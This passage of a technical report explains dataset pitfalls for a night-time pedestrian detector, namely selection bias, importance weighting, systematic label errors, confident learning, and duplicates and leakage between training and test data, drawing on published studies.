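If the bank based its decisions entirely on recorded information, inclusion in the data depends only on the input, and weights can correct the bias for any kind of applicant the bank approved at least some of the time. Often, though, the person deciding also knew something that nobody recorded. Suppose 1,000 applicants have identical files. A loan officer interviews them and approves 600, of whom 30 (5%) default. If 80 of the 400 rejected applicants would also have defaulted, the true default rate is 110 in 1,000, or 11%. Weights based on the files cannot correct the 5% figure,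 because identical files get identical weights. From the data alone, the analyst can tell only that the true rate is between 3%, if none of the rejected applicants would have defaulted, and 43%, if all of them would have.

The bank could narrow this range by approving a small random sample of the applicants it would otherwise reject. If it already assigns applicants to officers at random, it could compare lenient officers with strict ones, because the lenient officers' additional loans give some evidence about applicants the strict ones would have refused.

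A car maker introduces selection bias if its cars upload a clip only when the detector reports a pedestrian. If the detector misses someone on an otherwise empty road, the annotators never see the clip, so the detector looks almost perfect on the uploaded clips. To correct this, the maker could also upload a random one in every 1,000 of the other clips. Every clip would then have a known chance of inclusion, and each random clip would count 1,000 times as much as a clip triggered by the detector. The drawback is that many of the uploaded clips would show only empty road.

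### Reweighting large neural networks

Weighting the test results works for any kind of model, because it only changes how the analyst averages the errors. Weighting the training loss is less reliable. It affects which errors a simple model makes, because such a model cannot fit every record, but a large network can often fit the whole training set and then has no training errors to trade off.

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to distinguish 5,000 photographs of cats from 5,000 of dogs, weighting the two classes at ratios from 256:1 to 1:256. The weights strongly affected predictions early in training, but after 1,000 passes through the data they had no clear relation to the share of images classified as dogs. On average, 82% of the differently weighted networks agreed on a test image, compared with 78% of networks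 that differed only in their random starting point. The effect of weighting also faded in a language model that judged whether two sentences had the same meaning. A small replication, *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), supports these conclusions.

Penalising large parameters preserved part of the effect of weighting, as did batch normalisation, which rescales the signals between layers. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, did not. Removing examples of one class clearly changed the predictions, even though weighting did not.

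Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, supplied a theory for these results. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, explain the idea with whole-number weights, where giving an example a weight of 6 is equivalent to including six copies of it. With the usual loss functions, a linear classifier trained for long enough approaches the boundary farthest from the nearest examples of either class. Copying an example does not change its position, so the weights do not change this boundary.

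Wang and colleagues blame the loss function, rather than the size of the network, when weighting the training examples loses its effect. The usual loss falls exponentially as the model becomes more confident in a correct answer. When they replaced it with one that falls more slowly, the weights kept their effect even in networks that fitted every training example. Test accuracy was up to 9% higher than with the usual loss and the same kind of weighting. Their theory also requires much stronger weights than the standard ones. In the setting they analyse, a class ten times rarer needs a weight of about 1,000 rather than 10.

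Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, extended the negative result to methods that change the weights during training, including most methods that focus on the group the model currently handles worst. They proved that linear models and very wide networks trained this way end up close to ones trained without weights. A penalty on large parameters changes this only if it is strong enough to make the model noticeably worse on its training data. They conclude that progress needs either other methods or new loss functions. The loss proposed by Wang and colleagues is one such function.

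Both results concern the end of training, but developers often stop earlier. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, trained a small network on four kinds of handwritten digit, two with 100 examples each and two with 10. Without loss weights, the network distinguished the common digits by step 40 but did not separate the two rare ones until step 183. With loss weights, it had improved evenly on all four by step 70. In their simplified mathematical model, the delay for rare classes grows with the square root of the imbalance, and weighting removes this delay without changing the solution training eventually reaches.

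Weights also matter when developers keep a trained network fixed and refit only its last layer, since the layer often has too few parameters to fit every record. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, derived the weight that gives two classes equal error in an idealised version of this setting:

ρ = π₋/π₊ + (π₋/π₊ − 1) · δ / (2π₊ − δ)

π₊ and π₋ are the proportions of the rare and common class, and δ is the number of inputs to the layer divided by the number of records. If the rare class makes up 20% of the data and δ is 0.2, the usual weight is 4 but the formula gives 7. If δ exceeds 2π₊, no weight can equalise the errors. For a class that makes up 5% of the data, a layer with 1,000 inputs would therefore need more than 10,000 records. In the same theory, discarding records from the common class also equalises the errors, but leaves both classes with a higher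 error than the best weight does.

For the detector, the evidence supports trying a weight of 6 on night images while checking the night miss rate throughout training, since the benefit may fade. Changing the dataset is more dependable, but it requires discarding images or recording more. If the maker has 100,000 images, 5,000 of them taken at night, it could raise the share of night images to 30% by discarding about 83,300 daytime images. Recording about 35,700 more night images would achieve the same share without discarding any, and the new images could include the unlit roads missing from the current dataset, which weighting cannot add.

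## Annotation defects and systematic label error

New images of unlit roads help the detector only if someone labels the people in them. Annotators make mistakes in every large dataset, but a model can tolerate many of them if they are random. Systematic label errors do more harm because the model can learn their pattern.

### From class definition to audit

In *Automotive Perception Software Development*, Heyn, Habibullah and colleagues (2023) interviewed 19 people about how the car industry labels its data, in seven group sessions at three car makers, a supplier and an annotation company. They then discussed the results at a workshop with 25 participants. They grouped the difficulties with annotation under cost, quality, and guidelines and specification.

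For *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (2025), Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues held 19 interviews with 20 experts from six companies and four research institutes. They identified 18 types of annotation error: six of completeness, five of accuracy and seven of consistency. Some of the types, such as "insufficient guidance", are causes of wrong labels rather than kinds of error. The team discarded problems that came up three times or fewer, so the list may omit rare but serious ones. Four practitioners reviewed the list, and one of them, a safety expert at a car maker, compared it to a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA).

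Annotation starts with class definitions, and a typical error is to leave a case that no class clearly covers. If a pedestrian is defined as anyone on the road who is neither riding nor in a vehicle, annotators still have to decide how to label a person on a scooter. One interviewee described this problem to Saeeda and colleagues, and another had worked with a list of classes from the United States that had no trams. Simpler questions can help. In *From Label Error Detection to Correction*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2025) relabelled the pedestrians in KITTI, a widely used driving dataset. Instead of asking "Is this a pedestrian?", they asked whether the object was a real human and what the person was doing. This reduced ambiguity but required twice as many answers.

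Written guidelines turn the definitions into instructions, and poor ones lead to inconsistent labels. Vague guidelines leave annotators guessing, but guidelines can also be too long, and one expert complained of instructions that ran to 140 pages. Instructions can also change on the way from the car maker through its suppliers to the annotators, who often do not know what the labels are for. An interviewee in the study by Heyn and colleagues described hundreds of annotators reading a specification differently, so that the same type of object had one class in one image and another class in the next. He considered this a bigger problem than a box edge that is two pixels off. The workshop participants agreed. Consistency ranked first with five of their 31 votes on annotation, though three other topics got four each, and pixel precision got none.

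Small errors in the size of bounding boxes can matter if they all go in the same direction. One expert interviewed by Saeeda and colleagues warned that labels that underestimate an object's size cause trouble in collision avoidance. A detector trained on boxes that always cut off the feet could misjudge how far away a person is.

Annotation tools often suggest labels to save time. Abbaspour and colleagues describe platforms that use general image models such as SAM2 to outline objects before a person checks them. Annotators typically err at this step by accepting a wrong suggestion or failing to add what the model missed. An interviewee in the 2025 supply-chain study had seen annotators trust such tools too much. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, measured a related effect by comparing labels collected with and without a suggested class.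 Annotators favoured the suggested class in Pascal VOC and for kitchen objects in COCO, both collections of everyday photographs, but the effect was weak or absent in KITTI. The suggestions came from earlier annotators rather than a model, but people may well defer to a model in the same way.

Most annotator errors are missed objects, especially when annotators are tired or short of time. Extra annotators find more, but the number of objects kept depends on how the team combines their answers. Suppose each annotator has a 30% chance of noticing a dark figure on an unlit road, independently of the others. If the team keeps every box that at least one of three annotators draws, it keeps 1 − 0.7³ = 66% of these figures. If it keeps only boxes that at least two of them draw, it keeps 3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ = 22%, which is less than a single annotator would find. Adjudication, the step that settles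 disagreements, can therefore introduce errors of its own. In their 2026 study, Penquitt and colleagues avoided this by separating the task of finding objects from the task of classifying them. Annotators first marked everything that might be an object, each adding to the previous annotators' marks. At least 11 people then judged what each object was, and the team recorded the share of votes for each class, known as a soft label, instead of only the most popular class.

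The last step is to audit a sample. Auditors typically err by checking only the labels that exist. If an auditor reviewed the detector's 8,000 boxes on night pedestrians and found 98% of them correct, the result would look good but leave out the 2,000 people without a box. Full manual review is expensive, and one expert in the 2025 study called it uneconomic. Interviewees in the study by Heyn and colleagues agreed that annotation costs rise linearly with the number of labels but exponentially with their quality.

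### Three models of label noise

Statisticians describe label errors with a transition matrix *T*, whose entries give the probability that an example gets the label *i* when its true class is *j*:

*T*ᵢⱼ = *p*(label = *i* | true class = *j*)

In random noise, every label has the same chance of being wrong. In class-dependent noise, that chance depends on the true class. In input-dependent noise, it also depends on the image, so the matrix of label-error probabilities differs between kinds of image.

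The detector's missing boxes are input-dependent. Suppose 2,500 of the 10,000 night pedestrians wear dark clothes and stand away from street lamps, and the annotators missed 1,750 of these but only 250 of the other 7,500. Each row below gives one matrix for image patches that show either a pedestrian or background.

| Kind of noise | Pedestrian labelled pedestrian | Pedestrian labelled background | Background labelled pedestrian | Background labelled background |
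|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 20% | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Class-dependent, 20% of pedestrians | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 | 1 |
| Input-dependent: dark figures away from lamps | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0 | 1 |
| Input-dependent: all other pedestrians | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0 | 1 |

Averaging the last two rows over all night pedestrians gives the second row. An analyst who knows only that a fifth of the boxes are missing cannot tell which model applies. The terms can also mislead, because noise can be class-dependent even when boxes are missing completely at random. This happens if annotators overlook one pedestrian in five regardless of the scene, since only pedestrians have boxes to miss.

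### Why the pattern matters more than the amount

Suppose 100 image patches all show a similar dim, upright shape, which is a pedestrian in 60 of them and a post or a shadow in the other 40. A model that learns these frequencies correctly gives each patch a 0.6 probability of showing a pedestrian. If the car treats anything above 0.5 as a pedestrian, it will brake for all 100.

If the annotators flip 20% of all labels at random, the share of patches labelled "pedestrian" becomes 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56, and the car still brakes. If they instead miss 20% of the pedestrians and make no other mistakes, the share is 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, and the car does not brake, even though only 12 out of 100 labels are wrong, compared with 20 in the first case.

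Random flips at a rate ε change a true probability *p* to

0.5 + (1 − 2ε)(*p* − 0.5)

which stays on the same side of 0.5 as long as ε is below one half. They do have a cost. In the example the distance from the cut-off shrinks from 0.10 to 0.06, so the developers need nearly three times as many examples to establish which side the probability is on. Missing a share *d* of the pedestrians changes *p* to (1 − *d*)*p*, which reverses the decision for every *p* between 0.5 and 0.5/(1 − *d*). For *d* = 0.2 this range runs from 0.5 to 0.625.

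For the dark figures *d* is 0.7, so even a shape that is certainly a person gets a score of only 0.3. The detector learns to ignore people it could have recognised easily. If annotators missed every kind of pedestrian equally often, the developers could compensate by lowering the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.4. Because annotators missed dark figures more often, the developers would need a cut-off of 0.15 for them and about 0.48 for everyone else. Using 0.15 throughout would make the car brake for many posts and shadows.

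### Confident learning

Checking every label by hand is slow, so several methods use a trained model to pick out the suspicious ones. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, set out an algorithm that estimates how often each class receives each wrong label, and also lists the examples concerned. It works with any model that outputs probabilities:

1. Divide the data into, say, four parts. Train a model on three of them and use it to predict the fourth, then rotate until every example has a prediction from a model that did not train on it.
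2. For each class, average the probability that the models give that class over all examples with that label. This average is the class's threshold.
3. For each example, find the classes whose probability reaches their threshold. If there are several, take the most probable one. If there are none, leave the example out.
4. Count the examples for each pair of given label and likely true class, then scale the counts so that they add up to the actual number of examples with each label.
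5. Treat examples whose likely true class differs from their label as suspected errors, and remove them or send them to a person.

Each class has its own threshold because a model may be more confident about some classes than others. Suppose the threshold is 0.9 for pedestrians and 0.6 for riders. A picture labelled "pedestrian" with a probability of 0.65 for rider and 0.35 for pedestrian counts as a likely rider. A picture labelled "rider" with 0.7 for pedestrian and 0.3 for rider does not count as either, because both probabilities are below their thresholds. If 1,000 pictures have the label "pedestrian" and the method counts 800 as pedestrians and 50 as riders, it estimates that 50/850, or 5.9%, of the 1,000 are really riders.

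Northcutt and colleagues prove that the method finds the errors exactly if three conditions hold. Any errors in the model's probabilities must be within limits. Each label must be more likely to be given to examples of its own class than to examples of any other class. Finally, the noise must be class-dependent, meaning that the chance of a given mislabelling depends only on the example's true class. They consider this assumption reasonable for many datasets, since a leopard is more likely to be mislabelled as a jaguar than as a bathtub. It does not hold for the detector, whose annotators missed some pedestrians far more often than others.

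### An audit of ten test sets

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, audited the labels in ten popular test sets. They first used confident learning to flag suspicious labels, then showed flagged examples to five online workers each, along with the given label and the model's alternative. They counted a label as wrong if fewer than three workers agreed with it.

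| Test set | Content | Labels flagged | Confirmed, of those checked | Estimated error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits | 100 | 15% | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 | Small photographs | 275 | 20% | 0.54% |
| CIFAR-100 | Small photographs | 2,235 | 26% | 5.85% |
| Caltech-256 | Photographs | 2,360 | 19% | 1.54% |
| ImageNet | Photographs | 5,440 | 54% | 5.83% |
| QuickDraw | Sketches | 6,825,383 | 75% | 10.12% |
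| 20news | Newsgroup posts | 93 | 88% | 1.09% |
| IMDB | Film reviews | 1,310 | 55% | 2.90% |
| Amazon Reviews | Product reviews | 533,249 | 73% | 3.90% |
| AudioSet | Sound clips | 307 | 90% | 1.35% |

The average error rate was 3.3%, which is a lower bound because the workers saw only flagged examples. Experts also examined about 1,000 ImageNet pictures that the method had not flagged, and judged 16% of their labels to be wrong. Since the method had left 89% of ImageNet unflagged, the true error rate for the whole set is probably closer to 20% than to 6%. However, for more than half of the unflagged pictures whose labels were judged wrong, both the given label and the alternative applied. A clearly better label existed for only 3.2% of the pictures examined.

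When Northcutt and colleagues removed the label errors, the ranking of 34 models across all of ImageNet hardly changed. But on the flagged pictures for which the workers agreed on a different label, correcting the labels nearly reversed the ranking. NASNet, a large network, fell from first to 29th place, and the small ResNet-18 rose from last to first. The team calculated that ResNet-18 would overtake the larger ResNet-50 if such pictures made up 9% of the test set instead of 2.9%. Large models may be better at learning the annotators' habits, including their mistakes.

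The reversal calls for some caution because the team used a ResNet-50 to flag the ImageNet labels, so the subset consists of pictures on which that network disagreed with the given label. This selection probably favors ResNet-50 and similar networks, and ResNet-50 did rise to second place. Northcutt and colleagues also leave open whether the large models learned the errors in training or their designers tuned the models to the flawed test labels.

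### Missing boxes in driving datasets

Each picture, sketch, text or clip in the ten test sets has one label or a few. Driving images contain many objects, and the most common error is an unlabeled object. Brad Dwyer (2020) of the computer vision company Roboflow reported that a hand check of 15,000 images, which the online school Udacity had released for its self-driving car course, found problems in 4,986 (33%). Hundreds of pedestrians and thousands of vehicles had no bounding box, and 217 images had no labels although they showed vehicles, people or street lights. Some boxes were duplicated, far too large or drawn around nothing.

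According to VentureBeat, a contractor had labelled the images in Udacity's dataset partly by machine learning and partly by hand, but nobody established whether this caused the gaps in the labels. Udacity replied that the data were for teaching only and that it had never called them complete. That is a fair defence of the release, since a dataset is defective only relative to a stated use, but it doesn't help anyone who used the same files to train a model for real driving.

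More careful datasets also have gaps. Penquitt and colleagues found in 2025 that at least 18% of pedestrian labels in KITTI were missing or inaccurate. Their 2026 study covered all the main classes in four datasets, including Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes. Experts searched a sample of images for objects without a box, before and after the relabelling. The last two columns show how many missing boxes the relabelling revealed, first for all objects and then only for those at least 40 pixels high whose class was clear to most annotators.

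| Dataset | Objects without a box, original | Objects without a box, relabelled | Missing boxes, all objects | Missing boxes, large and clear objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 11.1% | 3.8% | 5,249 | 2,229 |
| COCO | 13.1% | 6.1% | 16,219 | 2,685 |
| KITTI | 41.5% | 11.6% | 22,710 | 961 |
| Pascal VOC | 18.6% | 9.3% | 3,654 | 761 |

The 41.5% figure for KITTI overstates its annotators' mistakes because Penquitt and colleagues counted objects in regions that the dataset's makers had deliberately marked "don't care". Most of the objects missing from its labels are also small or unclear, but the 961 large ones are more worrying for emergency braking. In every dataset, at most 2.6% of the original labels had the wrong class. As in the 2021 audit, the new labels changed the models' scores but left their ranking mostly the same.

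### Searching for wrong boxes by their loss

Confident learning in its basic form needs labeled examples, so it can't find objects that annotators failed to box. One alternative uses the loss from a two-stage detector, which first proposes regions that might contain an object, then classifies each region and adjusts its outline. A program computes the loss for each region by comparing the detector's result with the existing labels. The loss is high if the detector assigns a high probability to a pedestrian where there is no box, if it predicts a different class from the label, or if the labeled box is in the wrong place. The program sorts the regions by loss, and a person checks those with the highest loss.

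The method in *Identifying Label Errors in Object Detection Datasets by Loss Inspection* (2023) performed well on simulated errors, but real ones are harder to find. It found 96 real errors in KITTI, where 47.5% of the regions it proposed were genuine. A review found 50 errors among its top 200 proposals for COCO and 23 among its top 200 for Pascal VOC. Missing boxes were the most common type of error in both datasets, but none appeared among those proposals.

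Penquitt and colleagues compared this method with two others on pedestrians in the KITTI dataset. MetaDetect trains a second model to predict whether a detection is correct, and reports detections that look correct but match no annotated box. ObjectLab scores how likely it is that annotators overlooked an object or placed a box badly. The methods recovered hundreds of errors and saved the work of drawing boxes, which took an average of 44 seconds each. But even the best method missed up to 66% of the errors. The team also warned that careless checking of the proposals can introduce more errors than it corrects.

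### Measuring agreement

Teams can also look for label errors without a model, by having two people label the same images and comparing the results. The raw share of matching answers can mislead when one class is rare. Suppose two annotators each judge 1,000 patches and each mark 100 as pedestrians, but only 60 of these are the same patches. They agree on 60 pedestrians and 860 pieces of background, or 92% of all patches. Cohen's kappa corrects this for the agreement to expect by chance:

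κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ the agreement expected if both annotators assigned labels at random in the same proportions. Here *p*ₑ is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82, so κ is 0.10/0.18 = 0.56, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. It is easy to misread kappa as a percentage. Saeeda and colleagues, who had two researchers code every interview, report a kappa of 0.8 and equate it with 80% agreement. With two equally common categories, it would mean 90%.

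For boxes, the team first has to decide when two of them mark the same object. The usual measure is intersection over union, the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If two boxes of the same height are each 40 pixels wide and one is shifted 10 pixels sideways, the ratio is 30/50 = 0.6, which counts as a match under the common threshold of 0.5. With a shift of 15 pixels, the ratio is 25/55, or about 0.45, and the boxes don't match.

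Heyn and colleagues note that published tests of consistency between annotators exist, but that the industry does not yet seem to use them.

### Errors that everyone shares

High agreement shows that annotators label alike, but it is evidence that the labels are accurate only if their mistakes are independent. Suppose a set of night images contains 10,000 pedestrians and two annotators each find 8,000. If they miss people independently, about 6,400 pedestrians will be found by both. Their disagreements show that people are being missed, and an analyst can estimate the total as 8,000 × 8,000 / 6,400 = 10,000. If both annotators miss the same 2,000 because the figures barely show on their screens, they agree on every box and the same formula gives a total of 8,000. A third annotator with the same screen and guidelines would miss them too. In their 2021 audit, Northcutt and colleagues found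 "corrected" labels that were still wrong although all five workers had agreed on them.

Searching with a model has a similar weakness, because the model learned from the same labels. With 70% of the dark figures unlabelled, a well-trained model gives such a figure a pedestrian probability of about 0.3. If the threshold for pedestrians is 0.9, confident learning will not count the figure as a pedestrian. Loss-based search also ranks the unboxed dark figures low. The usual classification loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the label, so an unboxed dark figure scores −ln 0.7 = 0.36. An unboxed person in bright light, with a pedestrian probability of 0.95, scores −ln 0.05 = 3.0. The dark figures that annotators did box score −ln 0.3 = 1.2, so a reviewer starting with the highest losses would reach these correct labels before the missing ones.

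The same limit applies after release. Abbaspour and colleagues describe a production loop in which developers flag suspected labelling errors, send them back for relabelling and retrain the model. If the flags are based on the model's low confidence, the loop will correct errors where confidence is low and leave those the model has learned to reproduce with high confidence.

Finding a shared error requires evidence that does not depend on the same people, images and instructions. Reviewing a random sample of unflagged images helps if the reviewers have more time or better screens than the annotators. Another sensor can help too. One expert interviewed by Saeeda and colleagues projected labels from lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, onto camera images to check that they lined up. A person who appears in the lidar data but has no box in the photograph would stand out.

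The maker could also plant images whose correct labels are known. It could film volunteers in dark clothes walking beside a closed, unlit road, record their positions, and mix the footage with the ordinary images it sends to annotators, without telling them. If the annotators boxed 30 of 100 such appearances, the estimated miss rate would be 70%, give or take nine percentage points, assuming the appearances are independent.

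## Duplicate records and leakage between training and test data

Even a correctly labelled dataset can contain the same scene more than once. The effect depends on whether the copies are all in the training set or split between the training and test sets.

### Copies within the training set

In training, a scene that appears *k* times counts *k* times as much as a scene that appears once. Suppose one of the detector's recording cars waits at a red light for a minute, capturing ten images a second, while three people stand at the kerb. The dataset gains 600 images and 1,800 pedestrian boxes, all of the same three people. A team that counts boxes would overestimate the variety of its data, and each of the three people would have 600 times the weight of someone who appears in a single frame.

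The extra weight that duplicates get in training is not always harmful. *Localization Is All You Evaluate* (2023), a study of driving datasets, suggests that overlapping frames may help training as artificial variations of an image do. But a large model can memorise a record that is repeated many times in its training data. The clearest evidence of this comes from language models, because researchers can compare a model's output with its training text word for word.

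Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, searched four English text collections and found duplicates in all of them. One 61-word sentence about wedding designs occurred 61,036 times in the training part of C4, a collection of web pages. A model trained on such data copied more than 1% of its unprompted output from the training text. Removing duplicates before training reduced this copying by about 90%. Models trained on the deduplicated data predicted new text as well or better, although the datasets were up to 19% smaller.

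Later experiments confirmed that deduplication reduces memorization, but not always by as much. *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2023) found only a slight reduction in another family of models, Pythia. The deduplicated versions were trained on one and a half passes through their data, which may have offset part of the benefit. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) adds that any deduplication method fast enough for hundreds of gigabytes of text will miss some copies.

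### Copies shared with the test set

Suppose a share *q* of the test records have near-copies in the training set. The measured error is then

*q* · *e*(seen) + (1 − *q*) · *e*(new)

where *e*(seen) is the error on scenes that resemble training scenes and *e*(new) is the error on all others. Only *e*(new) matters for a car on unfamiliar streets. If the detector misses 30% of pedestrians in new scenes on unlit roads but 2% in scenes it has seen, and 80% of the unlit test images have near-copies in training, the measured miss rate is 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 30% = 7.6%. An analyst could conclude that the detector has nearly enough night images when it has far too few.

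Splitting video frames at random almost inevitably puts near-duplicates in both the training and test sets. If 80% of frames go to training, a test frame has a 96% chance (1 − 0.2²) of having at least one of its two immediate neighbours in the training set. At ten frames a second, that neighbour is a tenth of a second away. The overlap is likely to hide failures most in rare conditions such as night driving, because the same few drives would supply both the training and the test images.

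The detector in this example would miss 30% of new pedestrians whether or not the test revealed it. Overlap therefore mainly weakens the test as a control for catching other defects, and in an FMEA it belongs in the detection rating. Lee and colleagues point out that overlap also favours models and settings that overfit the training data, so developers who choose by a contaminated score may release a worse model. Leakage harms a model directly when the model learns to rely on an input that will be missing in use.

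### Eight types of leakage

In *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) define leakage broadly as a spurious relationship between a model's inputs and the outcome that results from data collection, sampling or processing. They distinguish eight types in three groups. The examples in the table are invented.

| Group | Type | How it could happen with the detector |
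|---|---|---|
| Training and test data not cleanly separated | No test set | The team reports the miss rate on its training images |
| | Pre-processing on both sets together | The team copies night images to balance the data and only then splits it, so copies fall on both sides |
| | Feature selection on both sets together | The team chooses the camera channels that work best on all images, including test images |
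| | Duplicates across the sets | A car uploads the same clip twice under different names |
| Illegitimate features | An input that will be unavailable in use or stands in for the answer | One input records whether the driver braked a second later |
| Test data not from the population of interest | Temporal leakage | The team trains on this year's drives and tests on last year's |
| | Training and test records that depend on each other | Frames from one drive are in both sets |
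| | Sampling bias in the test set | The team drops test images that annotators found difficult |

Kapoor and Narayanan illustrate illegitimate features with a published model that predicted high blood pressure using the patient's blood pressure drugs as an input. Knowing which drugs a patient takes makes that prediction almost unnecessary. They don't divide illegitimate features into subtypes because only knowledge of the task can show whether an input is legitimate. For dependent records, they cite a study that claimed to predict gene mutations in new patients but had images of the same patients in both the training and test sets. Their example of sampling bias is an autism study that excluded borderline cases, which are often the hardest to diagnose.

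Earlier writers did not count sampling bias as leakage. Kapoor and Narayanan include it because it also leads to overestimates of performance. A safety analyst who already has a row for selection bias should probably enter sampling bias there.

Their 2023 paper drew on 22 reviews and found leakage in 17 scientific fields, affecting 294 papers. The project's website, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, gives the latest count, from May 2024, as 648 affected papers in 30 fields, based on 41 reviews. One review in law found problems in 156 of 171 papers, and one in software engineering found them in 11 of 58. The list contains only reviews that found errors, so it cannot be used to estimate how common leakage is in science as a whole. *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle* suggests that the total is a vast underestimate, since systematic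 searches in many fields find leakage in most of the studies they sample.

### The civil war papers

Kapoor and Narayanan also tested whether leakage had changed a scientific conclusion. Political scientists try to predict civil wars from features such as a country's GDP and poverty rate. Several papers had reported that complex models, such as random forests, did far better than logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. A systematic search returned 124 papers, of which 12 focused on predicting civil war, used a separate test set and shared all their code and data. Four of the 12 contained errors, and they were the only four that claimed complex models were superior.

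In one of the four papers that Kapoor and Narayanan corrected, the researchers had filled in missing values for the training and test data together. This method estimates each missing value from the rest of the table, so training records can pick up information from test records. Two other papers misused a dataset whose gaps had been filled in earlier, and the fourth used inputs that were proxies for the outcome. After the corrections, the complex models did no better than logistic regression in three of the papers, and in the other their lead over it in AUC fell from 0.14 to 0.01.

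Leakage affected both simple and complex models, but it raised the scores of complex models more because they fit spurious patterns more easily. A leaky test can therefore change which model looks best. According to the project's website, nobody could have found these errors by reading the papers. Kapoor and Narayanan propose a 21-question form, the model info sheet, on which researchers explain why their results are free of each type of leakage. They found that the form would have exposed all four cases, but readers can verify the answers only with access to the code and data.

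### Maps of streets seen in training

In online mapping, a model draws the lane dividers, road edges and crossings around a car from its current sensor data, without a stored map. Researchers mostly train and test these models on nuScenes, recorded in Boston and Singapore, and Argoverse 2, recorded in six American cities. Neither dataset splits a driving sequence between training and test data, which works reasonably well for testing the detection of cars and people because they move. But roads don't move, and the recording cars drove the same streets many times, so the same roads can appear in both training and test data.

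*Localization Is All You Evaluate* found that 79% of validation samples and 86% of test samples in nuScenes lay within 5 m of a training sample. In Argoverse 2, the shares were 45% and 42%. The team then divided both datasets by location and retrained several models. The table shows the mean average precision of one of these models, MapTRv2, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Test data | nuScenes | Argoverse 2 |
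|---|---|---|
| Original split | 72.7 | 65.3 |
| New streets in the same cities | 26.2 | 55.2 |
| Other cities or districts | 21.4 | 45.5 |

Some of the drop may come from harder scenes, since the new test sets contain different streets, but other results point strongly to memorisation. With the original nuScenes split, an older model, MapTR, correctly drew a side road outside every camera's view and a lane divider hidden behind trucks. It processed each moment separately, so it could not have carried them over from earlier frames of the same drive.

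The overlap also made some design choices look better than they were. When the team trained MapTRv2 on four times as many frames from the same nuScenes drives, its score rose by up to 24.9 points on the original split but by at most 0.7 points on new streets. A company that relied on the original split might have paid to process the extra frames for almost no benefit. The ranking of the models stayed largely the same.

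### Searching images for near-duplicates

A million images form about 500 billion pairs, which are too many for a person to check and slow to compare pixel by pixel. A perceptual hash is a short code computed from an image that changes little when someone rescales the image or adjusts its colours. Many programs use 64-bit hashes and compare two images by counting the bits that differ. The hashes of unrelated images differ in about 32 bits on average, and developers commonly treat a difference of 10 bits or fewer as a sign of near-duplicates.

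*Improving Image Data Leakage Detection in Automotive Software* (Babu, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) compared two driving datasets by measuring the distance between training and test images. Cirrus, from Volvo Cars, has 6,285 images in seven sequences from different places. With five sequences used for training and two for testing, 47 pairs of training and test images were within a distance of 10, and none were closer than 4. For KITTI, the team trained on the first 5,231 labelled images and tested on the remaining 2,250. This split had 851 pairs at a distance of 0 and about 27,000 within 10, nearly 600 times as many as Cirrus. Some identical-looking KITTI images had file numbers thousands apart, so splitting the dataset by file number did not keep the same scenes out of both sets.

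The team made this split themselves from KITTI's training folder and did not examine the official test set. Their conclusion that studies using KITTI as a benchmark contain a systematic error is therefore too broad. It applies only to studies that divide the training folder in a similar way.

Babu and colleagues also deliberately leaked Cirrus test images into the training set, replacing the same number of training images each time. Mean average precision, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.486 without leakage, 0.595 when they leaked 10% of the test images and 0.835 when they leaked all of them. The large gain from leaking the first 10% makes sense for video, because many of the remaining test frames are close neighbours of the randomly leaked ones. On KITTI, the score rose only from 0.852 to 0.921.

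They propose the experiment as a test for leakage, reasoning that if adding the first 10% and 20% of the test images to the training data hardly improves the score, the split probably leaked already. But an easy test set would give the same result, because a model that already scores well has little room to improve. The hash search gives more direct evidence of leakage.

Image recognition researchers found the same problem earlier in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of small photographs. In 2019, Barz and Denzler reported that about 3% of the test images in CIFAR-10 and 10% of those in CIFAR-100 had near-duplicates in the training set.

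Which duplicates a program finds depends on how strictly it compares the codes. *Data Leakage Detection and De-duplication in Large Scale Geospatial Image Datasets* (2023) describes a search of aerial and satellite images that matches two images only if their 64-bit codes are identical. This is very fast, but it misses pairs whose codes differ by a single bit. A looser search can still miss important overlap, because two photographs of one street from opposite directions have very different codes. The mapping study found its overlap by using the recorded positions of the cars.

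### Searching text with MinHash

For text, a common method is MinHash, which finds documents that share many phrases without comparing every pair:

1. Represent each document by the set of its phrases, such as every run of five words. The similarity *s* of two documents is the number of phrases they share divided by the number of different phrases in both together. If each has 100 phrases and they share 80, *s* is 80/120 = 0.67.
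2. Use a hash function to turn every phrase into a random-looking number that is always the same for the same phrase, and keep the smallest number for each document. Two documents have the same smallest number with probability *s*. In the example, any of the 120 phrases is equally likely to have the smallest number, and 80 of them are in both documents.
3. Repeat this with *b* × *r* different hash functions and arrange the results in *b* bands of *r* numbers each.
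4. Treat two documents as a possible match if all *r* numbers agree in at least one band.

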